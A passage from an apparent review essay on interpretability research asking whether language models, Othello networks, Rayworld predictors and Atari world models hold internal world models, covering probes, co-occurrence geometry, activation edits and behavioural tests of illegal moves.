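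Gurnee and Tegmark left each country out of the probe's training in turn and measured the proximity error. For Lyon, this would be the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to the real Lyon than Lyon's own predicted position is. Random predictions give 0.5. For the 70-billion-weight model, the average error was 0.071 when the probe had trained on other places in the same country and 0.164 when it had not. The probe tended to put a hidden country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that the model has its own coordinate system and that the probe memorizes how to convert it into latitude and longitude.

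They call this only weak evidence, because a model could store which groups a place belongs to at several levels. If it also stored which places are in Europe and which speak Romance languages, a probe trained without Portugal could still put it near Spain. The same objection applies to their results for held-out centuries. The error for historical figures rose only from 0.115 to 0.119, but most centuries share much of their vocabulary with the centuries before and after them. For held-out boroughs of New York, the error rose from 0.262 to 0.433, not far from chance.

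Barenholtz made the test harder by hiding one continent at a time. Averaged word vectors, Pythia and the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 all failed. Llama-2 had an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, so its predictions were worse than giving every place the average coordinates. When the Americas were missing from training, the typical error in longitude was about 150 degrees. Llama-2 did somewhat better with hidden blocks of death years, scoring 0.19, far below its usual 0.78.

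### How much is already in the word vectors

Barenholtz's main challenge uses static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and trained the same kind of probe on the averages. Depending on the set of embeddings, R² was between 0.50 and 0.59 for places and between 0.42 and 0.57 for year of death. The probes therefore recovered about half of the variation from averages that ignore word order. In a study of depth, the corresponding baseline would be the raw picture or a simple compression of it.

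Some of the clues to a place's location are ordinary word associations. The vectors for eastern places tend to be closer to those for words with British spellings, such as "learnt" and "organising". Western places are closer to "ucla" and "purdue", and southern ones to "dengue". A probe can combine many such associations into a rough location, even though none of these words gives a coordinate.

Averaging cannot distinguish two towns that share a name, so Barenholtz also used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector. The table compares both kinds of vector with language models on the places that have an article vector. The third column gives the correlation between predicted and true latitude after subtracting each country's average, so a model that stores only country membership would score 0.

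| Source of the prediction | R² (latitude / longitude) | Correlation within countries | Median error (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 | 3,480 |
| Article vectors (Wikipedia2Vec) | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 | 2,448 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 | 1,192 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 | 758 |

The article vectors match Pythia on R², and for year of death their R² of 0.80 is statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2's 0.82. But Pythia's median error for places is less than half that of the article vectors. R² squares the errors, so a few places put on the wrong continent can offset better precision everywhere else. The article vectors also have the advantage of being already matched to the right place, whereas a language model has to identify the place from its name. Another advantage is that they come from Wikipedia,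 which also supplied most of the names.

Barenholtz argues that the language models' lead consists mostly of better sorting into countries and centuries, but one of the study's own analyses suggests that it also includes finer differences within countries. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear map could predict from a place's country. A new probe could then no longer tell the countries apart, yet its correlation within countries was 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, higher than before. The original probe probably used its weights mainly to separate countries, while the new one could use them for finer differences. After Barenholtz also removed whatever the static vectors could predict beyond country membership, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39.

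Llama-2 therefore stores more than country membership, unlike the model of the invented countries, though the extra information may be membership of smaller regions. Gurnee and Tegmark mention that about a quarter of the names in their world list include a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", so part of the order within countries could come from the names.

A different objection is that the probes need thousands of labeled examples, from which they might learn the geography. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, use far fewer. They take a few of the earliest and latest texts in a collection, such as State of the Union speeches, and subtract one group's vectors from the other's. Ranking all the texts along the resulting direction recovers much of their chronological order, so much of that order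 is already in the vectors before any probe is trained. However, speeches from the same period share names and topics, so this method does not answer Barenholtz's objection.

Barenholtz concludes only that decoding accuracy can't show whether language models have world models. The comparison covered two of the six lists and no model larger than the smallest Llama-2. It also doesn't apply to experiments that edit activations, since a static vector has no later layers whose behavior an edit could change.

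### From word counts to circles, lines and maps

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why word counts contain maps at all. Their starting point is a table of how often words occur near each other. Let Pᵢ be the probability of word i and Pᵢⱼ the probability of finding i and j close together. If the two words were unrelated, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The table records the departure from that value:

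Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

A pair of words that occurs together twice as often as chance predicts has an entry of 1/1.5, or about 0.67. The entry is 0 for unrelated words and negative for words that occur together less often than chance predicts.

Training a static word embedding is roughly equivalent to finding vectors whose dot products reproduce this table. (Multiplying the matching numbers in two vectors and adding the results gives their dot product.) The shape a group of words forms therefore depends on the pattern in its part of the table.

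The important assumption is that the entry for two months, years or places depends only on the distance between them. Karkada and colleagues found that this holds well for months and years in Wikipedia. January and March occur together about as often as May and July, and the entries shrink roughly exponentially as the interval grows.

Four seasons are enough to show how a circle results. Suppose the entry is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighboring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. The following vectors reproduce the whole table:

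| Season | Vector |
|---|---|
| Winter | (1, 0) |
| Spring | (0, 1) |
| Summer | (−1, 0) |
| Autumn | (0, −1) |

Winter and spring have a dot product of 0, and winter and summer have −1, as required. The four points lie on a circle in calendar order. Any other set of vectors with the same dot products is a rotation or reflection of this arrangement, so the counts alone determine the circle.

With more words, the vectors also contain faster waves. If x is a month's position in the year, scaled from −1 to 1, the components come in pairs, cos(kₙx) and sin(kₙx), with kₙ = πn. Apart from a common scaling factor, the size of the n-th pair approaches √(2σ/(1 + σ²kₙ²)) as the number of words grows, where σ is the distance over which co-occurrence fades. For σ = 1, the first pair has size 0.43 and the second 0.22. The slowest waves are the largest, so a plot of the two strongest components shows a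 circle. The faster waves add ripples in other dimensions.

Years have a beginning and an end, so they form an open curve instead of a circle. The curve's strongest component orders the years from earliest to latest. Places vary in two directions and form a curved sheet. For the 48 contiguous American states, Karkada and colleagues computed the waves that would arise if co-occurrence depended only on distance. They found similar patterns in word embeddings and in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. They judged the similarity by eye, and for Gemma they left out the strongest component because it mainly separated out states with two-token names.

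The waves also explain why linear probes work. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a linear coordinate such as latitude, and more waves improve the approximation. If a probe uses the r strongest components, its squared error shrinks roughly as 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map. Halving the squared error therefore takes about twice as many components for dates and four times as many for places.

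A wave-like map could also fail Barenholtz's test with hidden continents. Suppose a network stores longitude x as sin x for places between 0 and 90 degrees east, which keeps them in order. A probe trained only on places between 0 and 30 degrees learns to multiply by about 60, because sin 30° is 0.5. At 90 degrees, where sin x is 1, it predicts 60 degrees, which is 30 too low. The failed predictions for hidden continents are therefore evidence against a map with a uniform scale, but not against every continuous map.

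### Why a hidden variable makes the circle robust

Karkada and colleagues then removed the evidence that seemed to produce the circle. They set every entry for a pair of months to zero, as if the months occurred together no more often than by chance. They recomputed the vectors for all 25,000 words, with 1,000 numbers per word, and the months still formed a circle in the correct order.

The months stay in order because many other words also depend on the season. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. December and January keep similar vectors because they occur near similar words, even if the table contains no direct link between them.

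In the mathematical version, the time of year, t, is a hidden variable. Each seasonal word i is most common at its own time tᵢ:

P(i | t) = P(i)[1 + g(t − tᵢ)],

where g is largest at zero and falls as t moves away from the word's peak. Averaging over the year gives a co-occurrence table in which each entry depends only on the interval between two words' peaks. The symmetry that the first argument had to assume now follows from the hidden variable. The strength of the main waves grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words, whereas deleting the links among 12 months changes only 144 entries. With enough seasonal words, the deletion makes almost no difference.

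Karkada and colleagues tested this on much smaller vocabularies. Ten seasonal words were enough to put the months back in a circle after the deletion, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not.

### Does this explain the map away?

Gurnee and Tegmark contrasted "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" with representations that reflect the real world, and concluded that their probes supported the second. But static word vectors, which are as clear a case of superficial statistics as any, produce much of the same map. The map alone is therefore no reason to think Llama-2 has learned anything more sophisticated than which words occur together. This objection seems correct, and it also bears on whether a map counts as something a network has learned or as a trivial consequence of its data.

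Text statistics reflect facts about the world, so contrasting the two is misleading here. Lisbon and Porto occur in similar contexts because they are in the same country, and "ski" occurs near "December" because of the weather in the northern hemisphere. The hidden variable in Karkada and colleagues' model is a fact about the world the text describes. If a world model is a representation of that world's state, then a vector that varies systematically with location can qualify even if it comes from counting co-occurrences. On this reading, the co-occurrence account explains how a model acquires a map, and implies that static embeddings contain a crude one.

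Such a map shows how people write about the world, which can differ from how the world is. In Karkada and colleagues' embeddings of years, the curve has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. A good test would therefore use cases where text and world differ. Barenholtz suggests items described as having a different place or date from the one their names imply. In an invented example, a story sets a town called San Marcos in northern Norway. A static vector for "San Marcos" would not change, but a language model that tracked the story's geography should shift its representation of the town toward northern Norway.

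Language models can make at least one adjustment of this kind. The static vector for "May" lies off the circle of months because "may" is also a verb. When Gemma is given only the word, its representation stays out of place through all the layers. When the prompt begins "The month of the year is", later layers bring it much closer to the circle. This shows that context can correct the position of a familiar word, but not that a model can place a town from a description.

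Correlations between pixels also weaken with distance, as in the account of image generators that rely on local windows. But an image generator receives its pixels already arranged in a grid, while a language model's input doesn't arrange towns on the globe. Recovering that arrangement from correlations among words is therefore less superficial than using correlations among pixels.

### Does the model use its map?

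Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's. They found some that tracked location or date across every kind of name in a list. In the smallest Llama-2, the activity of one such "time neuron" had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Their prompts named a famous work and its creator and ended "was written in 19", so the model had to predict the decade. Holding the neuron's activity at different values changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book.

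They also switched off two space neurons and two time neurons, one at a time, and listed the Wikipedia passages where prediction suffered most. One passage calls Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. Without one of the space neurons, the model's penalty for the word "Europe" rose by 1.97, so the word's probability fell to about 14 percent of what it had been. Most of the passages affected by the other space neuron described climate. The time neurons mattered most for titles of songs and albums, where the connection with dates is looser.

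These neurons influence some geographical predictions, but Gurnee and Tegmark list only the ten worst-affected passages for each neuron, so the results do not show how much the neurons matter in general. Also, a neuron that helps to predict "Europe" may represent whether a place is in Europe instead of a coordinate, the same possibility as in the example of the three invented countries.

A more direct test is to edit the coordinates. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, did this in two smaller language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, using probes' gradients as in the Othello study. They trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from the last layer's activations. Moving a city's earlier activations toward its true coordinates made the classifier more accurate, moving them away made it less accurate, and random noise had no effect. They also gave Tokyo the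 coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan and China, but not enough to change its answer.

They then had GPT-Neo name each city's country by completing a sentence that ended "is located in the country of". Moving the activations toward the correct coordinates raised accuracy by only 0.0018, about one more correct answer per 550 cities. Moving them away lowered it by 0.496, to nearly zero.

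Chen, Gan and colleagues take the second result as evidence that GPT-Neo uses the coordinates, and suggest that the first edit did little because the model was already near its best. But if a drop of 0.496 took accuracy almost to zero, the model had been right about only half the cities. Better coordinates should have corrected many of the remaining mistakes if the model relied on them to choose a country. The large drop is also hard to interpret, because an edit that increases a probe's error can keep pushing the activations further from anything the network normally produces. A random edit of the same size would help rule this out, but the researchers report that control only for the classifier. The Othello edits were more convincing because they produced the particular moves that the edited board allowed. The equivalent here would be for GPT-Neo to place Tokyo in Argentina after an edit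 moved its coordinates there.

Edits have worked better for positions that a prompt describes. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave a version of Llama-3.2 short descriptions such as "The cup is above the table." The task is closer to Othello than to geography, since the model has to get the arrangement from its input. Just before the model answered a question about an object's position, they added to its activations a direction that stood for a different position. The answer matched the new position in 74.3 percent of 600 trials. The edits succeeded every time for "above", "below" and "left", but only 5 times in 100 for "behind".

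Part of this success may come from edits that made a word such as "above" more likely without changing the model's representation of the scene. Tehenan and colleagues made the edit at the last token before the answer and counted a trial as successful when the answer contained the intended word, so such an edit would count as a success. Asking where the table is in relation to the cup would help to test this explanation. If the edit had moved the cup above the table in the model's representation, the model should answer "below".

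## Board games and visual scenes put through the same experiment

Editing activations changed Othello-GPT's moves almost exactly as intended, but it moved objects in Stable Diffusion's pictures only part of the way and barely improved GPT-Neo's geography. The experiments used different networks, training data and scores, so they can't show whether scenes are harder to edit than board games. Brodjian and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training the same kind of network on Othello and on an artificial visual world called Rayworld. They call a model editable if changing its activations has the same effect on its next prediction as changing the state inside the program that generates the data.

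### The two worlds

Brodjian and colleagues took the eight-layer transformer from the original Othello study and trained it separately on four versions of the game, which combine two rule changes. Under the first change, players place discs next to existing ones instead of enclosing a line, though the colors of the discs still affect which moves are legal. The second change removes flipping.

Without flipping, a disc keeps the color of the player who placed it, so a list of moves shows the board much more directly. If the usual placement rule still applies, color is redundant, because each square can hold only one color. If the squares are shaded like a chessboard, the two starting black discs are on dark squares and the two starting white discs are on light ones. All the squares on a diagonal have the same shade, so a diagonal never contains both colors of disc and nobody can enclose anything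 along it. In a row or column, a player can enclose only a single opposing disc, so the new disc lands two squares from another of the player's discs, on a square of the same shade, and the pattern continues for the whole game.

In Rayworld, two discs drift in straight lines across a flat area. An observer views the area along a fan of rays, and each ray records the brightness of the disc it hits, if any. Each frame is a strip of numbers, 128 in the standard version and as few as 5 in others. A nearby disc covers more rays than a distant one and can hide it. The simulator's state is eight numbers, made up of two coordinates and two velocity components for each disc. The network receives only the frames and learns to predict the next one. In a variant called blink, discs disappear for several frames at a time.

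All the networks predicted their worlds well. They closed at least 99 percent of the gap between a predictor that ignores the history and the best possible predictor, so weak prediction can't explain the failed edits.

### Three ways to edit the network

Each test changed one fact at step 20 of a new sequence, either the color of an Othello disc or the position of a Rayworld disc. The researchers then tried to make the same change in the network with three editors:

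- Pseudoinverse steering uses a linear probe. If the probe reads the state ŝ = Wz + b from activations z, and the edited state is s*, the new activations are z + αW⁺(s* − ŝ). The pseudoinverse W⁺ gives the smallest change in activations that produces the desired change in the probe's reading, and α scales that change. At α = 1, the probe reads the edited state exactly.
- Gradient steering uses a non-linear probe and repeats the edit at later layers, much as the original Othello study did.
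- The inverse map is a small network, g, that learns to predict activations from the simulator's state. The researchers replace the activations with g(s*), so this method needs no probe.

The main score is the edit index, (d₀ − d₁)/(d₀ + d₁), where d₀ is the distance from the new prediction to what would happen in the original world, and d₁ is its distance to what would happen in the edited one. Both distances count only the squares or rays that the edit should change. If d₀ is 9 and d₁ is 1, the index is +0.8, and if the distances are equal, it is 0. A second score, edit fidelity, is the fraction by which the edit reduces error over the whole prediction. Brodjian and colleagues count an editor as successful if its index is at least +0.4 and its fidelity at least 0.25.

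### A readable state that probes cannot steer

The table gives the linear probe's score for each trained network, followed by the edit index for each method. A probe score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than a fixed guess.

| World | Linear probe | Pseudoinverse steering | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Othello, adjacent placement | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
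| Othello, adjacent placement, no flipping | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Othello, usual placement, no flipping | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, 128 rays | 0.872 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
| Rayworld, blink | 0.907 | +0.02 | −0.09 | +0.51 |
| Rayworld, 8 rays | 0.886 | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.71 |
| Rayworld, 5 rays | 0.850 | +0.14 | −0.10 | +0.81 |

The state is decodable in every world, but standard Othello is the only one where all three editors succeed. In Rayworld, the probes can read the discs' positions but cannot be used to change them. After pseudoinverse steering with α = 1, the linear probe reads the new position exactly, yet the disc does not move in the predicted frame. The inverse map does move it, so activations that produce the right frame exist, but steering with the probes does not find them.

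In the simplest Othello variant, the probe scores perfectly but editing fails completely. The failure is less surprising given that no game in this variant contains a black disc on a light square, so the network never had to learn how such a disc would affect the game.

The variant with adjacent placement and no flipping shows more clearly that an edit can fail because the researchers fitted the editor to too wide a range of situations, even though the network can respond correctly to the change. No method worked when they fitted it to activations from every step of the game. When they fitted the inverse map only to activations from step 20, its edit index rose from −0.03 to +0.86. The same map also worked at nearby even-numbered steps but failed at odd-numbered ones, where the other player moves.

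Adjacent placement does not always prevent steering either. Chawla and colleagues used a variant with disappearing discs that also let players move next to their own discs, and linear probes still steered its board. But the researchers edited all eight layers, scored the results differently and trained on a mixture of games. Either those differences or the other rule changes could explain why the two studies disagree.

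The probe scores also mean different things in the two worlds. The following scores are for non-linear probes.

| World | Raw input | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.809 | 0.583 | 0.976 |
| Rayworld, 128 rays | 0.885 | 0.945 | 0.973 |
| Rayworld, blink | 0.809 | 0.870 | 0.979 |
| Rayworld, 8 rays | 0.877 | 0.919 | 0.932 |

Training accounts for much of the Othello score but very little of most Rayworld scores, because a frame already shows roughly where the discs are and a non-linear probe can compute the rest. Training helps more in blink, where the network has to carry a hidden disc's position forward from earlier frames. It also makes position easier to read with a linear probe, raising the standard Rayworld score from 0.738 for an untrained network to 0.872 for a trained one, but the disc still can't be steered.

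### What the Rayworld network seems to compute

Brodjian and colleagues tested several simpler explanations for the failure and found support for none of them. They gave the 8-ray network the same interface as the Othello network by turning each of the 421 possible frames into a token, but steering still failed. In one variant they shaded the discs so that every small movement changed the frame, and in another they surrounded the area with five observers. These changes raised the linear probe's score to 0.962 and 0.979, but neither steering method had an edit index above +0.02.

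Steering improved when the probes predicted something closer to the observer's view. These probes predicted each disc's region instead of its coordinates, with regions based on how a disc looks to the observer. With them, pseudoinverse steering reached +0.51 and gradient steering +0.60 in the 5-ray world. Even an ordinary grid of 30 cells helped in the 8-ray world, raising gradient steering from −0.07 to +0.35. The grid probe steered better even though its score was only 0.535, compared with 0.932 for the probe that predicted coordinates.

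The two networks also seem to work differently from layer to layer. In standard Othello, the inverse map worked only after the fourth and fifth layers. Stopping the last two layers from drawing on earlier positions in the sequence barely affected the network's predictions. The network therefore seems to assemble the board by the middle layers and then calculate legal moves from it. At the last layer, a probe could still read the board with a score of 0.976, but edits no longer worked, much as Hazineh and colleagues had found.

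The Rayworld network has no comparable stage. When the researchers passed each layer's activations directly to the part of the network that produces frames, a rough version of the next frame appeared by the third layer and most of the frame by the fifth. The inverse map began to work at about the same depth. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that the early layers shift the recent frames along and the later ones refine the result, without computing the discs' positions in two dimensions.

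The inverse map's success therefore does not show that the network represents the scene. The map translates disc positions into a partial picture of the next frame, and the network completes it. Remembered examples cannot fully explain the result, because replacing the activations with an average from the ten most similar training examples gave an index of only +0.33 in standard Rayworld, compared with +0.59 for the map. But the map may itself supply the geometry, since it has learned to turn coordinates into pictures. A powerful probe raises the same problem in the opposite direction when it computes the answer instead of finding it in the activations.

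### The causal state

To explain these results, Brodjian and colleagues use the idea of a causal state, which Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield set out in *Computational Mechanics*. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same causal state if

P(future | h) = P(future | h′)

for every possible future. The causal state is the smallest summary of the past that still allows the best possible predictions. Any difference between histories that has no effect on the future drops out.

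Suppose the first frame shows a motionless disc from the side, which reveals its distance. Every later frame shows it from the front along a single ray, where it looks the same whether it is near or far. A near disc and a far disc then lead to identical future frames, so their histories belong to one causal state, and a network can discard the distance and still predict perfectly. If a later frame might show the side view again, the possible futures differ, and the network has to retain the distance to predict perfectly.

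A causal state can therefore be coarser than the simulator's state, leaving out distinctions the simulator makes. Brodjian and colleagues propose defining a shortcut this way. They suggest that in standard Othello, few summaries simpler than the board predict equally well, while Rayworld allows coarser ones that do. Their networks already predict almost optimally, so training would not push larger versions to represent the missing distinctions.

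When the history does not determine the state, the best summary of that history is the probability of each possible state. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from small processes with hidden states, for which they could calculate these probabilities. A linear projection of the activations closely matched the intricate pattern formed by the calculated probabilities. This supports the idea that what a network needs for prediction shapes its representations, though the experiment does not test whether anyone can steer those representations.

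Brodjian and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the viewpoint from frame to frame. The network received a frame at one position in the sequence, and at the next position it received the viewpoint it had to predict. In the main version, the second of these positions could use only the activations from the first, so the network had to prepare a summary that would work for any viewpoint. The table gives the edit index for the 8-ray world.

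| Training | Pseudoinverse steering | Gradient steering |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed viewpoint | +0.21 | −0.07 |
| Changing viewpoints, access only to the prepared summary | +0.55 | +0.42 |
| Changing viewpoints, access to the full history | −0.79 | −0.61 |

Steering succeeded when the network had to summarize the earlier frames before it received the viewpoint, but failed when it could still access those frames afterward. With 128 rays, the restricted version improved only to +0.20 and +0.14, which did not meet the researchers' own standard for success.

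The test supports the hypothesis, but the successful network differed in two ways. It had to handle unknown viewpoints, and it was restricted to passing everything through a single set of activations. Brodjian and colleagues do not report a network with the same restriction and a fixed viewpoint, so some of the improvement could come from the restriction alone.

Causal states also explain only part of the steering results, because they determine which distinctions a network must keep but not how it represents them. With five observers, future frames show almost exactly where the discs are, so the causal state should distinguish most positions, yet steering still failed. A network can keep the positions by storing recent frames, and its activations then need not contain a direction that stands for "farther left". The researchers' account of shifted and refined frames therefore explains the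 five-observer result better than a coarse causal state does.

### A transformer and a diffusion model on Atari games

Rayworld doesn't show whether a diffusion model would behave the same way. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) compares a transformer called IRIS with a diffusion model called DIAMOND on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Both systems are world models in the stronger sense, simulators that predict how a game will continue. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024) reports that DIAMOND trained on 100,000 actions per game, about two hours of play.

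Zhang took the true positions of the ball and paddle from the Atari's memory, so the labels did not depend on another network. The table gives R² for linear probes on Breakout.

| Source | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 |
| IRIS, best layer | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 |
| DIAMOND, best layer | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 |

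Probes can recover the ball's position from both models, with scores of at least 0.95 in Pong. In DIAMOND, the horizontal position is easiest to recover at the narrowest part of the network. At one later layer, a linear probe fails with an R² of −0.27 while a non-linear one reaches 0.91, so the layer still encodes the position, but not linearly.

Overfitting may partly explain the negative scores for raw pixels and the untrained model, which makes the gap between trained and untrained models harder to interpret. Zhang also trained probes on shuffled labels, which contain nothing to learn, and their R² was about −0.5. A probe that avoided fitting noise would have scored close to 0, so these probes overfit badly. In Rayworld, where the baselines had enough data and the probes could be non-linear, untrained networks came much closer to trained ones.

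Probes could read the ball's horizontal position almost as well from the part of IRIS that compresses each frame into tokens (R² of 0.83) as from the best transformer layer (0.85). Learning to predict the game therefore added little to what a probe could read from a single frame, although the transformer may represent motion, which these probes did not test.

Zhang's edits do not show that the models use the ball's position. Zhang pushed the activations of one IRIS layer along a probe's direction, and larger pushes changed the predictions more, with a correlation of at least 0.96. But almost any direction could produce that result, and Zhang did not compare the edits with random ones or check whether the predicted ball moved to the intended place. That second check matters because steering in Rayworld raised the edit index from −0.93 to −0.10, which means the prediction changed a great deal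 without matching the edited world. Zhang also made no edits to DIAMOND, so the comparison between a transformer and a diffusion model covers only decoding.

### Taking the Othello method to pictures

Both studies found that researchers can often decode the state of a visual world from a network trained to predict it, but they give no reason to expect that the Othello method of steering along probes will then work. In Othello, relabeling the discs as "mine" and "yours" was enough to find directions the network used. In Rayworld, the researchers found no such directions in fixed-viewpoint networks with any set of continuous coordinates they tried, and the closest equivalent was a description of how the discs look.

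This may help explain why the edits to Stable Diffusion partly worked. A foreground mask and a depth map both assign values to places in the picture, so the probes were changing something already arranged like the output. The Rayworld results suggest that edits to an object's coordinates in space would be harder, and Ding's failed attempts to turn the viewpoint in PixArt-α are consistent with this. This is only an analogy, because Rayworld frames are strips of brightness values and its discs have no texture, background or caption.

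Rayworld edits also last for only one prediction. On 32 test cases, the inverse map gave an edit index of +0.61 at the edited frame, but the index fell to −0.63 one step later. The transformer processes the original history again at each step, and one edited frame does not outweigh all the frames before it. Brodjian and colleagues made the change last by using the network to rewrite the earlier frames as well. This required running the discs' motion backward, which is easy in Rayworld but would be impossible in most real scenes.

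An edit is easier to sustain in a recurrent network, which carries forward a stored set of activations and updates it at every step instead of rereading the history. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, trained a recurrent network on two colliding discs. A single edit to a disc's velocity, confined to four directions in the space of the network's 192 activations, redirected the network's predictions for the next 12 steps. However, the training had included sequences with altered velocities, and edits to position failed the tests for unintended effects. A follow-up, *Compact but Moving* (2026), adds that the four directions give access to the network's state but are not a complete state themselves.

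None of these experiments edits a diffusion model. The Rayworld model produces the next frame in a single forward pass, while Stable Diffusion refines a picture over many steps. Later steps could undo an edit, as later layers did in Othello-GPT, or could adjust the rest of the picture to fit it. Testing this would require training a diffusion model on a world like Rayworld, where the researcher knows the correct result of every edit.

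## When outputs break the rules a model seems to represent

A network's outputs can break the rules of a world even when a probe can decode that world's state from the network's activations. For example, a linear probe can identify the current intersection 99 percent of the time from the activations of a transformer trained on routes through Manhattan, yet the directions the transformer generates imply streets that could not exist. Researchers find such failures by studying the network's behavior, so they don't need to choose labels for a probe. However, a missing representation is only one possible cause of these errors.

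### Two histories, one state

Many behavioral tests count how often a model's next move is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified Connect-4 to show how little this can prove. Players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that chooses columns at random picks a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, even though it keeps no record of the game.

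Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations. They count a model as accepting a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 1 percent. Suppose each column has room for three discs. The compression test checks whether a model accepts the same continuations after histories that lead to the same state, such as "1, 2" and "2, 1", which both leave one disc in each of the first two columns. The distinction test checks whether a model picks up the differences between histories that lead to different states, such as "1, 1" and "1, 2". Any single next move is legal after either, but two more discs in column 1 fit only after "1, 2".

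The researchers applied both tests to transformers trained on directions between taxi pickup and drop-off points in Manhattan. Each sequence names an origin and a destination and then lists compass directions. One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that would be shortest if street lengths were slightly different, and a third from random walks. In the table, compression is the share of cases in which a model treated two equivalent histories alike, and distinction is the share of true differences it detected.

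| Training routes | Legal next turns | Intersection probe | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Part of the failure on distinction may come from the standard, because a model that has learned to predict efficient routes would reasonably give a legal turn in the wrong direction a probability of less than 1 percent. The compression scores are harder to explain this way. If two trips reach the same corner with the same destination, the best way to continue doesn't depend on how they got there.

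Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that each model's directions implied, adding a false street only when no real one could account for the directions. The map for the random-walk model contained flyovers and streets labeled northwest that ran east. A map drawn from correct routes with random errors inserted at the same rate was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors alone do not explain the model's map. But the map summarizes the model's outputs and does not show what is stored in its activations.

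Detours made the shortest-route model much less reliable. At each step, with a set probability, the researchers replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one and let the model continue. Without detours, 99 percent of its trips were valid, compared with 69 percent when each turn had a 1 percent chance of a detour and 8 percent when the chance was 10 percent. Training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so a 1 percent chance would divert roughly a third of trips. The 30-point fall therefore suggests that most diverted trips failed. The random-walk model, whose training data included many inefficient routes, still produced valid trips 97 percent of the time when half its turns were detours.

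The two original Othello networks performed differently on the same tests. The network trained on random games did well on both tests and played almost perfectly after detours, which is consistent with the successful edits to its internal board. The one trained on championship games did badly on both and failed as soon as a detour took it off its expected path.

Language models of that time had similar trouble with small logic puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues fixed the arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it accepted the same further clues for both in only 21 percent of cases. GPT-4 is an old model, so this result is weak evidence about current ones.

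### Provoking illegal chess moves

The taxi tests depend on the 1 percent threshold. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the threshold by searching for a single illegal move. They trained 24 small transformers on lists of chess moves, then had a program play White against each one, with the network's most probable move as Black's reply. Their strongest attacking program checks every legal move for White and plays the one that leads the network to give the highest probability to an illegal reply.

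The table shows the percentage of games in which each of two networks, both trained by ordinary next-token prediction, made an illegal move. Each test used 1,000 openings from the network's own training data.

| How White chose its moves | Trained on 10 million random games | Trained on 16 million human games |
|---|---|---|
| The network's preferred legal move | 17 | 29 |
| A random legal move | 67 | 11 |
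| The move most likely to cause an illegal reply | 97 | just under 40 |

On ordinary test games, networks trained on the larger datasets made legal moves at least 99.75 percent of the time. Even a low error rate adds up over a game. A network whose moves are legal 99.9 percent of the time would play at least one illegal move in about 7 percent of games if it made 75 moves in each. The attacks led to illegal moves in far more games than this accumulation would explain.

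The network trained on human games seemed safer mainly because the openings were familiar. When each game began with 30 random legal moves per player, the strongest attack succeeded 86 percent of the time. Training on good games had apparently kept the network in positions it could handle but had not taught it all the rules for moving pieces.

Balogh and Jelasity also questioned whether the networks used the boards that linear probes could decode. One of their attackers chose moves that maximized the probe's error, but it caused fewer illegal moves than random play did. When this attacker succeeded against the random-game network, about 86 percent of the illegal moves were also illegal on the board that the probe decoded. In most of these cases, the correct information was available but the network's choice of move didn't reflect it.

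They conclude that the decoded boards have little causal role. However, they examined only the last layer, where edits to Othello networks also had almost no effect, even though edits to earlier layers worked. Their result shows that information can go unused at the end of a network, but earlier layers may still have used it.

### Orbits without Newton's law

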